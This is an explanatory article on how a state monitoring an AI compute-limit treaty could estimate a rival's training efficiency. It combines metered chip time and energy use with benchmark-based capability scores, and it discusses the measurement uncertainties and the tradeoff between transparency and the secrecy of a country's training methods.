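# Inferring a rival's AI training efficiency from monitored compute and observed model performance

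## What a monitoring state can see and what it can work out

Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model. To verify compliance, each party would have to let the others take measurements at its data centers. A state could also combine these measurements with public tests of the finished model to estimate how well another state turns computing into capability, which the other state may regard as a secret.

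In this example with invented numbers, two states have agreed to cap training at 10^25 arithmetic operations per model. The host state has a data center metered under the agreement, and the monitoring state receives the readings. In March, the readings show that a single job ran for a little over three weeks and used roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, well under the cap. Four months later, the company that ran the job publicly releases a model, and engineers in the monitoring state test it. It does about as well as a model that one of their own companies trained in the same months using 6 × 10^24 operations. The host's company apparently got the same result with a third of the computing, and the monitoring state has learned this without seeing any of the company's code.

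### Training compute, and why agreements count it

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the long computation that sets them, in which the computer repeatedly gives the model examples, scores its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the score. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. It defines a training run broadly, to include both the first big run on general data (pre-training) and the later stages that refine the result, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

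Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in something like scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. An AI chip is a processor that specializes in doing many of these operations in parallel. The chip usually used for comparison is Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, computing at a lower precision and at half their peak rate, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, a thousand H100s would finish the run in the example above in 23 days.

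The training recipe is everything else that goes into making the model: the architecture (how the parameters connect), the data, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), the schedule, and the later training stages. Two teams with equal compute and different recipes will get different models. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a recipe yields for a given amount of training compute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that improvements in algorithmic efficiency cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability about threefold every year. By the same estimate, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

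Because the worry is about what models can do, Scher and colleagues would prefer a treaty that limits capability directly. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and by then it is too late for a limit. By contrast, a developer can estimate compute in advance, and an inspector can check it during the run. Compute also depends on physical hardware, and Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that states can control a physical asset more easily than data or algorithms.

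This literature seems to treat compute as a rough measure of danger at best. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call the size of a pre-training run "sometimes a proxy for risk" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats compute thresholds as an initial filter for picking out models that might be risky. Researchers also disagree about what to count, particularly whether to include compute used after pre-training.

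Proposed limits on training compute also differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements and verification schemes, four of which name a limit above which training would be illegal. These limits range from 10^24 FLOP, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, to 10^27 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the lowest limit would have prohibited it.

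### What a treaty would measure

The proposals would have parties hand over much of the same information. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of where AI chips are, five include reports of how their owners use them, and five include monitoring of power consumption, mainly to find undeclared data centers.

The chip register is the simplest source of information. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would list every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and update the list at least every 90 days. Each entry would give the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where available. Inspectors could check the list by counting the chips on site, and cameras could then show whether any leave. The number of chips multiplied by hours gives an upper limit on how much computing a site can have done.

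Power readings bring that ceiling closer to the computation the chips actually performed, because a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an inspector can convert energy consumption into an approximate FLOP figure. But the paper warns that power readings alone do not distinguish AI training from, for example, a climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often power-based detectors raise false alarms.

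Network traffic helps distinguish training from answering users' questions, because the chips in a training run have to exchange large amounts of data throughout, while chips used only to answer questions need to exchange much less. Classifiers that combine power and network readings with measurements from inside the machines have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but this was on a research dataset, where presumably nobody was trying to evade detection.

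The operator also declares what each job was and how much compute it used, and inspectors check whether the declarations add up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which power meters and similar sensors supply the expected total for a whole data center, and the declared jobs have to account for all of it. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". It is meant to show that too few chip-hours are left unexplained to accommodate a secret run, but it also produces a compute figure for each declared job.

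Figures of this kind could become available without a treaty. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to keep the records, in a database with a row for every workload and the chip-hours it used. The public would see only aggregates, which are not enough for the inference in the example, but the individual rows would be enough.

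Some proposals would give inspectors much more than a compute total. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, Scher and colleagues would require the host to show inspectors all of the training code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise describes a review of the code behind monitored training runs, so that inspectors can spot novel methods. An inspector with this access doesn't need to estimate the host's efficiency from outside, because the training method can be read directly. The inference matters under lighter agreements, where the host deliberately withholds its code and data and believes that a compute figure gives nothing away.

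No treaty of either kind is in force as of early December 2026. So far, the United States and China have mostly agreed to talk. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and adds that the two sides will set up a channel for AI-related incidents. In November, after Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary described an agreement that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these commitments provides for monitoring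 compute in data centers.

The technology is not ready either. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the devices they describe still need building and stress-testing. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team that includes American and Chinese researchers, conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

### From two facts to a third

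A model's capability depends on its training compute and its training recipe. If the monitoring state knows how capable a model is and how much compute went into it, whatever the compute does not explain must come from the recipe. The state can therefore work out how efficient the recipe is without seeing it, just as someone can work out a car's fuel economy from the size of the tank and the distance it covered without inspecting the engine.

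The monitoring state needs a baseline for comparison, which it can get by finding out how much compute its own companies used to train their models and how those models score. It also has to match the training run it monitored with the model released later, which may be hard if the data center ran several large jobs around the same time. If the host keeps the model to itself, there is no public score, and the monitoring state can't infer how efficient the training was.

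What a rival might learn in this way comes at three levels, which call for very different amounts of evidence:

- *That the host is more efficient.* Rough figures will do for this. Suppose the meter in the example could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The run then used somewhere between 1.3 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and even the high figure is half of what the monitoring state's own company spent.
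- *By how much.* Here the meter's error goes straight into the answer. With the same uncertainty, the host's advantage could be anything from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4.5, and that is before anyone has asked whether the two models are really equally capable.
- *How the host does it.* The two facts say very little about this. A threefold advantage could come from one new architecture, or from better data, or from three unrelated improvements worth a factor of 1.44 each. It could also come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and then part of the real cost lies in somebody else's data center.

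A company that fears for its trade secrets is presumably worried about revealing how it trains models efficiently, but a government may not need to know those methods to tell whether it is falling behind.

A side-channel attack is a different and more direct way to learn a recipe. A chip's power draw rises and falls as it works through the layers of a model. Someone who samples it many thousands of times a second, or records the chip's electromagnetic emissions, may be able to infer the architecture from the pattern. This depends on fine detail, so an obvious defense is to average the readings over an hour or a day before they leave the building. Averaging does not prevent the inference described here, because average power multiplied by time still gives the total energy, and the monitoring state needs only one total per run from the data center. The other input is a test result, which the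 host's own company made possible by releasing the model.

### Transparency against security

Arms control has a general version of this problem, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but whatever it reveals may make it less secure. They consider this the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. For example, an inspector who counts warheads at a military base also sees how the base works. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol partly because inspectors would have needed access to civilian biotechnology companies, including their trade secrets.

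In their account, the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the inspectors see beyond what they came for, and what the other side's intelligence agencies already know. A mechanism might involve no tradeoff if it demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing extraneous, or if it revealed only what the rival had already found out by other means.

A compute meter can reveal extra information even if it reports only the quantity that the treaty limits. In the example, that information came from combining the reading with a fact from outside the treaty. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as the protection of sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", but a scheme could protect all three perfectly and still let a rival work out the host's efficiency. The usual argument is incomplete because "extraneous" information has to include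 what a reading implies once the model is public. By that standard, a meter that reports a total reveals more than whether the run stayed under the limit, which is all the treaty requires.

Monitoring would reveal little new about training compute in host states whose companies already publish their figures, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did before the dispute over its training costs. For many other models the figure is not public, so a measurement taken under the treaty would give the monitoring state new information. When Scher and colleagues charted the training compute of notable models, they had confident estimates for only some of them.

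The estimate has a legitimate use, even though it is also a leak. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets up an international technical body that tests models from declared training runs to find out how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. The body needs to know this because a limit of 10^24 FLOP permits more capable models each time training methods improve. To limit who learns this, the draft allows other parties to receive a summary of the test results, but gives them no access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. These restrictions achieve very little for a model already released publicly, since any party can run its own tests.

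## From power, time and chip counts to training compute

The instruments in the proposed treaties record how many chips a site has, how long the chips ran and how much electricity they drew, but none of them counts arithmetic operations. The monitoring state has to work out training compute from those figures, either by scaling down what the chips could do at full speed or by starting from the energy they used.

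### Chips, time and utilization

The first route multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × running time in seconds

The number of chips, their peak arithmetic rate and the length of the training run are easy to get. The chip register lists the number and type of chips, the manufacturer publishes the peak rate, and power readings show when the job started and stopped. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that goes into the model's necessary calculations. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips.

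Suppose a training run uses 16,000 chips for 60 days at 40% utilization, and each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second (about the same as an H100).

- At peak, the chips would together perform 16,000 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
- At 40% utilization, they perform 6.4 × 10^18.
- Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the run takes about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Researchers already use this formula for models whose developers disclose their hardware. *Estimation*, a guide to filling in the research organization Epoch AI's database of AI models, applies it to a 2020 image model that took roughly 2,500 days of computing on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Using the chip's peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 30%, the formula gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

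The operator of a data center can calculate utilization from training speed instead of assuming it. Training data comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a predictable number of operations, about six for every parameter plus an amount that depends on the length of the text. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a figure of 57.9 billion FLOP per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. Nvidia's GB200 chip peaks at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at full utilization it would process about 43,000 tokens per second. If it processes 17,000, utilization is 39%.

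But this calculation needs the token count, as Scher and Thiergart point out, and a treaty that keeps inspectors away from the training code would probably not provide it. The monitoring state then has to guess utilization from other training runs, where it varies a lot. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs, but recent measurements are often lower. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 25% across 608 training jobs that a research group ran on one H100 cluster over two weeks in 2025. Jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%, while the largest, on 5,888 chips, averaged 14%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large language model built for multi-step tasks, gives 21% for the first stage of training. Utilization can vary even on identical hardware. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a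 family of Romanian language models, reports a range from 12.4% to about 51% for five sizes of model trained on the same four H100s.

In the example, 25% utilization would mean 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and 50% would mean 4.1 × 10^25. So the monitoring state could know the exact chip count and running time and still be uncertain by a factor of two. It could narrow this range somewhat by considering who did the training. A company that uses 16,000 chips for a single two-month run presumably tunes it more carefully than most of those 608 jobs were tuned, since they came from 26 people using 80 different configurations. But coordinating more chips is harder, and the low figure for the 5,888-chip jobs suggests that this can reduce utilization a lot.

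This uncertainty is less of a problem for treaty inspectors than for someone estimating efficiency. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume a utilization at the high end of what similar clusters have achieved, so that a host can't hide extra computation by running its chips better than expected. That assumption is useful for checking whether a run could have exceeded a limit, but an efficiency estimate needs the most likely utilization. A deliberately high value would overstate the compute used and make the host's training method look less efficient than it is.

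Utilization can also be measured without seeing the code. Nvidia's chips have built-in counters that record how much of the time their matrix-multiplication units are busy. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, estimate utilization by multiplying that share by the ratio of the chip's actual clock speed to its maximum. In controlled tests on two generations of chips, the estimate was nearly always within two percentage points of the true utilization, once they had corrected for some wasted operations. On the 608 real jobs, it differed from the utilization that the training software reported by 6 points on average, and some of the largest gaps were due to errors in the software. If a treaty gave the monitoring state an average of these counters for each run, that would remove most of the guesswork. But the readings would come from the host's own machines, so the monitoring state would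 need some reason to trust them.

### Energy

The second route needs no assumption about utilization, because a chip that does more work draws more power:

training compute = (total energy − idle and overhead energy) ÷ energy per operation

The 16,000 chips in the same 60-day run would fill 2,000 servers of eight chips each. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, report that an eight-chip H100 server draws about 1.8 kilowatts when idle and averages up to 7.8 kilowatts while training a language model. The meter reading and the energy per operation below are made up to fit the earlier example.

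1. The meter at the edge of the site shows that the run used 24.3 gigawatt-hours.
2. Some of that went to cooling and other building equipment. Epoch AI assumes that a modern data center uses 1.08 times as much electricity as its computers do, so about 22.5 gigawatt-hours reached the servers.
3. The servers would have used 5.2 gigawatt-hours just by being switched on for 60 days (2,000 × 1.8 kilowatts × 1,440 hours). That leaves 17.3 gigawatt-hours, or 6.2 × 10^13 joules, for the training itself.
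4. If tests on the same type of chip show that each operation costs 1.9 trillionths of a joule, the run took about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The overhead in the second step depends on the building. Newkirk and colleagues use a factor of 1.1 in one example and allow another 10% for power conversion and switching losses. Inspectors can avoid much of this uncertainty by moving the meter closer to the chips. According to Baker and colleagues, a few ordinary electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, but inspectors then have to estimate and subtract the power used by everything in the building other than the chips. Measuring each chip separately would remove that problem, but it might require redesigning the servers and adding thousands of devices.

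Manufacturers' power ratings are a poor substitute for metered power. The servers that Newkirk and colleagues studied are rated at 10.2 kilowatts, and none averaged close to that. The researchers estimate that a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s running for 90 days would use 49 gigawatt-hours, compared with 68 if every server drew its rated power. Power also depends on the job, and their language-model runs averaged between 5.9 and 7.8 kilowatts per server. The largest of these runs used 64 servers, and the researchers caution that clusters with tens of thousands of chips may behave differently.

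The last step, inferring utilization from power, is the hard one. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it was unclear how closely power follows utilization. Enskat and Wiesner (2026) have since tested this in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, using almost 3,000 single-chip training runs across six types of chip. Power rose roughly linearly with utilization for each type, but at different rates. An extra percentage point of utilization added 4.5 watts on Nvidia's A100 and 1.2 watts on AMD's MI210, so an inspector can't apply a calibration from one type of chip to another.

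Enskat and Wiesner could predict power with an error of about 10% when they fitted one line per type of chip. The error fell to about 1% when they fitted a separate line for each number format and each batch size (the number of examples the chip processes at once). They also found that a chip can draw substantial power while doing little computation. When it processed one example at a time, utilization was below 1.3%, but the chip still drew about 60% as much power as it did with 128. They think production training mostly avoids such low utilization because operators want to keep the arithmetic units busy.

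Enskat and Wiesner predicted power from utilization, but a monitoring state has to infer utilization from power, which makes the errors larger. If an A100 draws 300 watts, a 10% error is 30 watts. At 4.5 watts per percentage point of utilization, that is an error of nearly 7 points, or the difference between 40% and 33%. The error is larger for chips with a smaller gap between idle and full power.

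Baker and colleagues explain that the energy per operation varies with the number format and with how often the chip has to fetch data from memory. It also rises with clock speed, because a faster clock increases the power draw by more than it increases the rate of computation. Cooling matters too, because a hot chip has to slow down. When Meta trained Llama 3, for example, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues think the inspector may still be able to keep errors small by knowing what kind of workload is running. Without that knowledge, the inspector may end up with a list of possible totals, one for each kind of workload that fits the readings.

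### A test on two chips

In 2026, a researcher tried the whole procedure on a workstation with two linked V100s. The researcher played an inspector who could read measurements from the machine but couldn't see the training code.

The first version of the estimator used three signals: the power draw of each chip, the share of time its memory was active, and the amount of data passing between the two chips. It took the energy used above the idle level and subtracted allowances for moving data within and between the chips, along with a fixed overhead for each second of running time. It then divided the remainder by the energy used per operation. The researcher calibrated the allowances, the overhead and the energy per operation on runs with a known number of operations.

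The test runs came from a script that trains a transformer on random tokens. The researcher varied the model's width and depth, the sequence length, the batch size and several other settings to produce 91 configurations, then dropped three that left the chips idle too often. The remaining 88 each ran ten times. Software calculated the true number of operations in each run from the sizes of its matrices. The researcher then calibrated the estimator on a random two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this 200 times with a new split each time.

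| Version of the estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and traffic between chips | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals and running time | 10.4% |

Leaving out two of the signals made the simple estimator more accurate, which surprised the researcher. This also helps treaty designers, because power meters are much easier to install than devices that tap the links between chips. Even the worst of these median errors is small compared with the factor-of-two error from guessing utilization. But with a median error of 15%, half of the configurations had larger errors, and many were off by more than 20%. A real training run may keep much the same configuration for weeks, so if the estimator is wrong about that configuration, a longer run won't average the error away.

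The experiment differs greatly from training in a real data center. According to Pedersen and colleagues, an H100 has about eight times the peak 16-bit rate of a V100. The V100's lowest precision is 16-bit, so the experiment couldn't test the 8-bit and 4-bit formats that some large runs now use. Using two chips in one machine also avoids most of the delays of training on thousands, where chips wait for each other across a network and hardware failures interrupt the run. Training on random tokens keeps the chips busy, but it doesn't require loading a real dataset from storage, and the model doesn't learn anything useful.

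The measurements were also easier to get. The power readings came from the chips' own sensors, while a treaty would probably rely on external meters, and Newkirk and colleagues note that the two can disagree systematically. The researcher also calibrated and tested the estimator on the same two chips. A monitoring state might have to calibrate on its own chips and hope that the result holds for the host's, which may have different cooling and software. The error also grows when an operator tries to make the power readings misleading.

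### What a total leaves ambiguous

Even if the host is completely honest and the meter is accurate, a total can mean several different things.

**Number format.** A chip can do more operations per second if it stores each number in fewer bits. The H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second is for 16-bit arithmetic, and it doubles in 8-bit. If the 16,000 chips in the example had reached 40% of their 8-bit peak, they would have performed about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, twice as many as in 16-bit over the same 60 days. In practice, the gain is somewhat less than double. When Pedersen and colleagues timed large matrix multiplications on a GB200, 8-bit was about 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit, and 4-bit was about 3.4 times as fast as 16-bit.

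Training runs also mix formats, so the peak rate has to be an average weighted by how much work the chip does in each. If half of the operations on an H100 are 16-bit and half are 8-bit, the effective peak is about 1,320 trillion FLOP per second. This is below the midpoint of the two formats' peak rates because the 16-bit half takes longer. Formats can change during a run, too. Pedersen and colleagues followed a run on 6,144 GB200s whose engineers switched from a mixture of 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic to 16-bit only while they looked for bugs. The number of operations per second hardly changed, but utilization rose because it was now measured against a lower peak.

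A reported utilization is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which peak it refers to. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures 4-bit training against the chip's 16-bit peak, which is a reasonable way to compare speeds but doesn't show how busy the chip was. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A treaty could set a different rule, but an efficiency estimate has to apply the same rule to both countries' models.

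**Executed and necessary operations.** Chips often do more arithmetic than the model needs. The main reason is recomputation. To save memory, the training software discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. Recomputing all of them adds about a third to the work. In one run that Pedersen and colleagues examined, on 256 GB200s, the software reported a utilization of 26% while the chip counters showed 34%, and recomputation explained nearly all of the difference. Padding also adds operations because chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill any incomplete blocks with zeros. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, this typically adds 2–3%, and at most about 9%.

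This extra work uses energy, so a power meter records it, but a count based on parameters and tokens leaves it out. If the monitoring state used metered operations for the host's model and necessary operations for its own company's, the host could look a quarter less efficient than it is, only because its engineers chose to save memory.

The host's own figures may be wrong too. For a job on 288 chips, the software reported a utilization of 54%, which made the job look like one of the most efficient on the cluster. Pedersen and colleagues found that the software had overcounted the operations by a factor of about three because it didn't account for a feature of the model's architecture. The corrected figure was 18%. The error was unintentional, but a declaration to a treaty body based on that software would have overstated the job's training compute by the same factor.

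**Restarts.** Large runs stop and start. The 6,144-chip run covered 711 hours of training and appears in the records as 174 separate jobs, or about one every four hours. An observer would have to recognize that these jobs belong together and add them up. A failed run also usually returns to its last saved state and repeats some of the work, so some of the chips' operations contribute nothing to the finished model. Restarting also takes time. For Beam, including the warm-up after restarts lowers utilization from 21% to 18%, so applying the 21% figure to all of the chip-hours would overstate the model's training compute by about a sixth.

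A data center may be used to train several models at once while also running small experiments and answering customers' questions. A meter at the edge of the site measures only the total power use. Meters on individual servers can separate the jobs if the host says which servers worked on which job. Analysts still need a rule for dividing the power used by shared equipment, such as cooling and network switches, among the jobs.

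The monitoring state wants to know the compute used in the final run, which produced the released model, excluding earlier experiments and failed attempts. Modern training makes the final run hard to define. After Beam's first stage of training, its developers trained it on another 950 billion tokens in two further stages. They then trained two specialist models, one for reasoning and multi-step tasks and one for helpfulness and safety, and used both to teach the single model they released. Someone watching the data center would see several large jobs and have to decide which to count.

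Epoch AI counts the compute for the first stage of training and for any already trained models used as components, and records fine-tuning compute separately. Other rules would be defensible, as long as the monitoring state applies the same one to the models it uses for comparison. The host could declare which job led to which release. Otherwise, the monitoring state can use timing to match them, but a model may come out months after its training ends, and several releases may share one first stage.

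A developer sometimes publishes enough information to work out its training compute. For most language models, training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count. A model with 100 billion parameters, all used on each token, that trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the monitoring state could look for a job of that size. When the developer has published both the parameter and token counts, monitoring would serve mainly to confirm the estimate.

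### Utilization and algorithmic efficiency

Two companies could use the same training recipe and still need very different amounts of chip time. Suppose each trains the same model with 10^25 FLOP on chips that peak at 10^15 FLOP per second. The first company reaches 25% utilization and needs 11.1 million chip-hours, while the second reaches 50% and needs 5.6 million. The second company looks twice as efficient in chip-hours because it runs its hardware better. Its algorithmic efficiency is no higher, since both companies used the same number of FLOP to get the same model.

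Large differences of this kind can have trivial causes. Pedersen and colleagues describe a run that trained a model for robots on 256 H100s with a debugging setting left on. The chips spent most of each training step waiting for unnecessary checks to finish. When the team turned the setting off, utilization rose by a factor of 2.5. The same training would then take 60% fewer chip-hours, with no change to the model, the data or the number of operations needed.

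Changing the number format can have a similar effect. A company that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic needs fewer chip-hours for the same number of operations. If the model turns out equally good, the company's algorithmic efficiency, measured in FLOP, hasn't changed. A figure in chip-hours, such as the one DeepSeek published, therefore has to be converted to FLOP before it can be used to estimate algorithmic efficiency.

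A monitoring state that takes the first route to training compute can easily confuse the two kinds of efficiency. If it assumes 40% utilization for the 16,000-chip run when the host actually reached 50%, it will estimate 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 4.1 × 10^25. The host's recipe will then look 1.25 times as efficient as it is, and the monitoring state will have mistaken good engineering for a better algorithm. The energy route is less prone to this mistake because busier chips draw more power. Its estimate can still be wrong if the engineers reduced the energy needed per operation, for instance by using fewer bits, and the monitoring state calibrated its estimate on the old method.

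## From test results to a single capability score

The monitoring state also needs a number for how capable the finished model is. Engineers get it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark is rarely enough to compare two countries' models.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can only distinguish models within a limited range of ability. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists scores on three generations of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that are easy for people and have been hard for AI. Ten of the entries since June 2026 scored 98.5% on the first generation. Seven of those ten also have scores on the third, ranging from 35% to 100%. The first generation is saturated, meaning that so many models score near the top that the test can't rank them.

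A test that is too hard also hides differences between models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small both scored under 3% on the third generation, which makes them look equal, but on the second generation Haiku scored 61% and Inkling 82%.

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, but it can happen faster. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult math problems, was one of the hardest benchmarks available in late 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name had scored 98% on it by September 2026.

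The two models' scores may also come from different tests. If the host's model scores 60% on one benchmark and the monitoring state's model scores 80% on another, the raw scores don't show which model is better. The monitoring state could run both models on the same tests, but that requires access to both, and some older models it wants as a baseline may no longer be available.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

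Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with both problems by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assumes that three numbers determine a model's score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability score, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The approach resembles item response theory, which researchers use to analyze human exams, but it uses average scores on whole benchmarks instead of individual answers.

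Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

- For GPT-4, 3 × (1.60 − 2.0) = −1.2, and the sigmoid of −1.2 is 0.23. The predicted score is 23%.
- For GPT-5, 3 × (2.65 − 2.0) = 1.95, which gives 88%.
- Two later models with capabilities of 4.0 and 4.5 would score 99.8% and 99.9%. The benchmark would be saturated, and a large difference in capability would almost vanish from the scores.

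The formula also works in reverse, giving a model's capability from its score. If the monitoring state's own model scores 80% on this benchmark, its capability is about 2.46. If the host's model never took that test but scored 60% on a harder one, with a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 2, its capability is about 2.60. The host's model is therefore stronger, despite its lower percentage.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a program must estimate them along with the capabilities. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a model tested on the second but not the first can be placed on the same scale. To keep these links reliable, the team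 dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The program adjusts all the estimates to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

The scale has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. It has no natural unit either. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, a 2019 language test called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The team also found that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubles with each increase of about 0.19 units in capability score.

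### How well the score predicts

The formula accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Across the whole dataset, the mean squared error is 0.0098, so predictions typically miss by about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% works about as well as the sigmoid, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact shape of the curve.

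Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic put more effort into code and Google DeepMind more into images. They also cite Burnham's finding that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is roughly general capability. The other, which Burnham calls "Claudiness", is high for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and math.

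A host can therefore look inefficient to the monitoring state because it spent its training compute on abilities that the chosen benchmarks barely cover. Ho and colleagues think their benchmark collection probably leans toward math and reasoning. Their estimate of overall progress is fairly robust to the choice of tests. In 95 of 100 trials in which they dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated annual improvement stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. But that trend is estimated from many models, and a comparison of two models has much less data to average over.

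A benchmark's difficulty also can't be estimated precisely when nearly every model scores close to zero on it. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, so a model that does well on one of them could get too high a capability score.

### The index today

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of these estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covered 41 benchmarks as of mid-2026, and ProPakistani (2026) reported that it ranked 198 models in June. Epoch AI rescales the estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, so one point equals about 0.04 of the paper's units. In June, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, a gap of less than a month of progress at the rate measured in the paper. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was level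 with Claude Fable 5.2 on the index by late November.

A monitoring state could use the index as it stands, with some care. Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model when new results come in, so an AI model's score can shift even if nobody has retested it. Both scores in a comparison should therefore come from the same edition. According to Aigazine, a 2026 update also changed the index to use the best result across all settings for models that can run in several modes.

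Epoch AI staff say that they give priority to the most advanced models, so results for smaller ones are patchier. That could be a problem under a treaty with a strict compute limit, because the monitoring state might want to compare small models. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for math, software engineering and cybersecurity, which would help the monitoring state check whether a host's apparent lead is confined to one field.

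### Test setup

To estimate efficiency, the monitoring state wants to know how much capability the training run produced, but a test score also depends on how the test was run.

ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of ARC Prize's test, puts a model into unfamiliar grid games without telling it the rules or the goal. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, though Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a special setup. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

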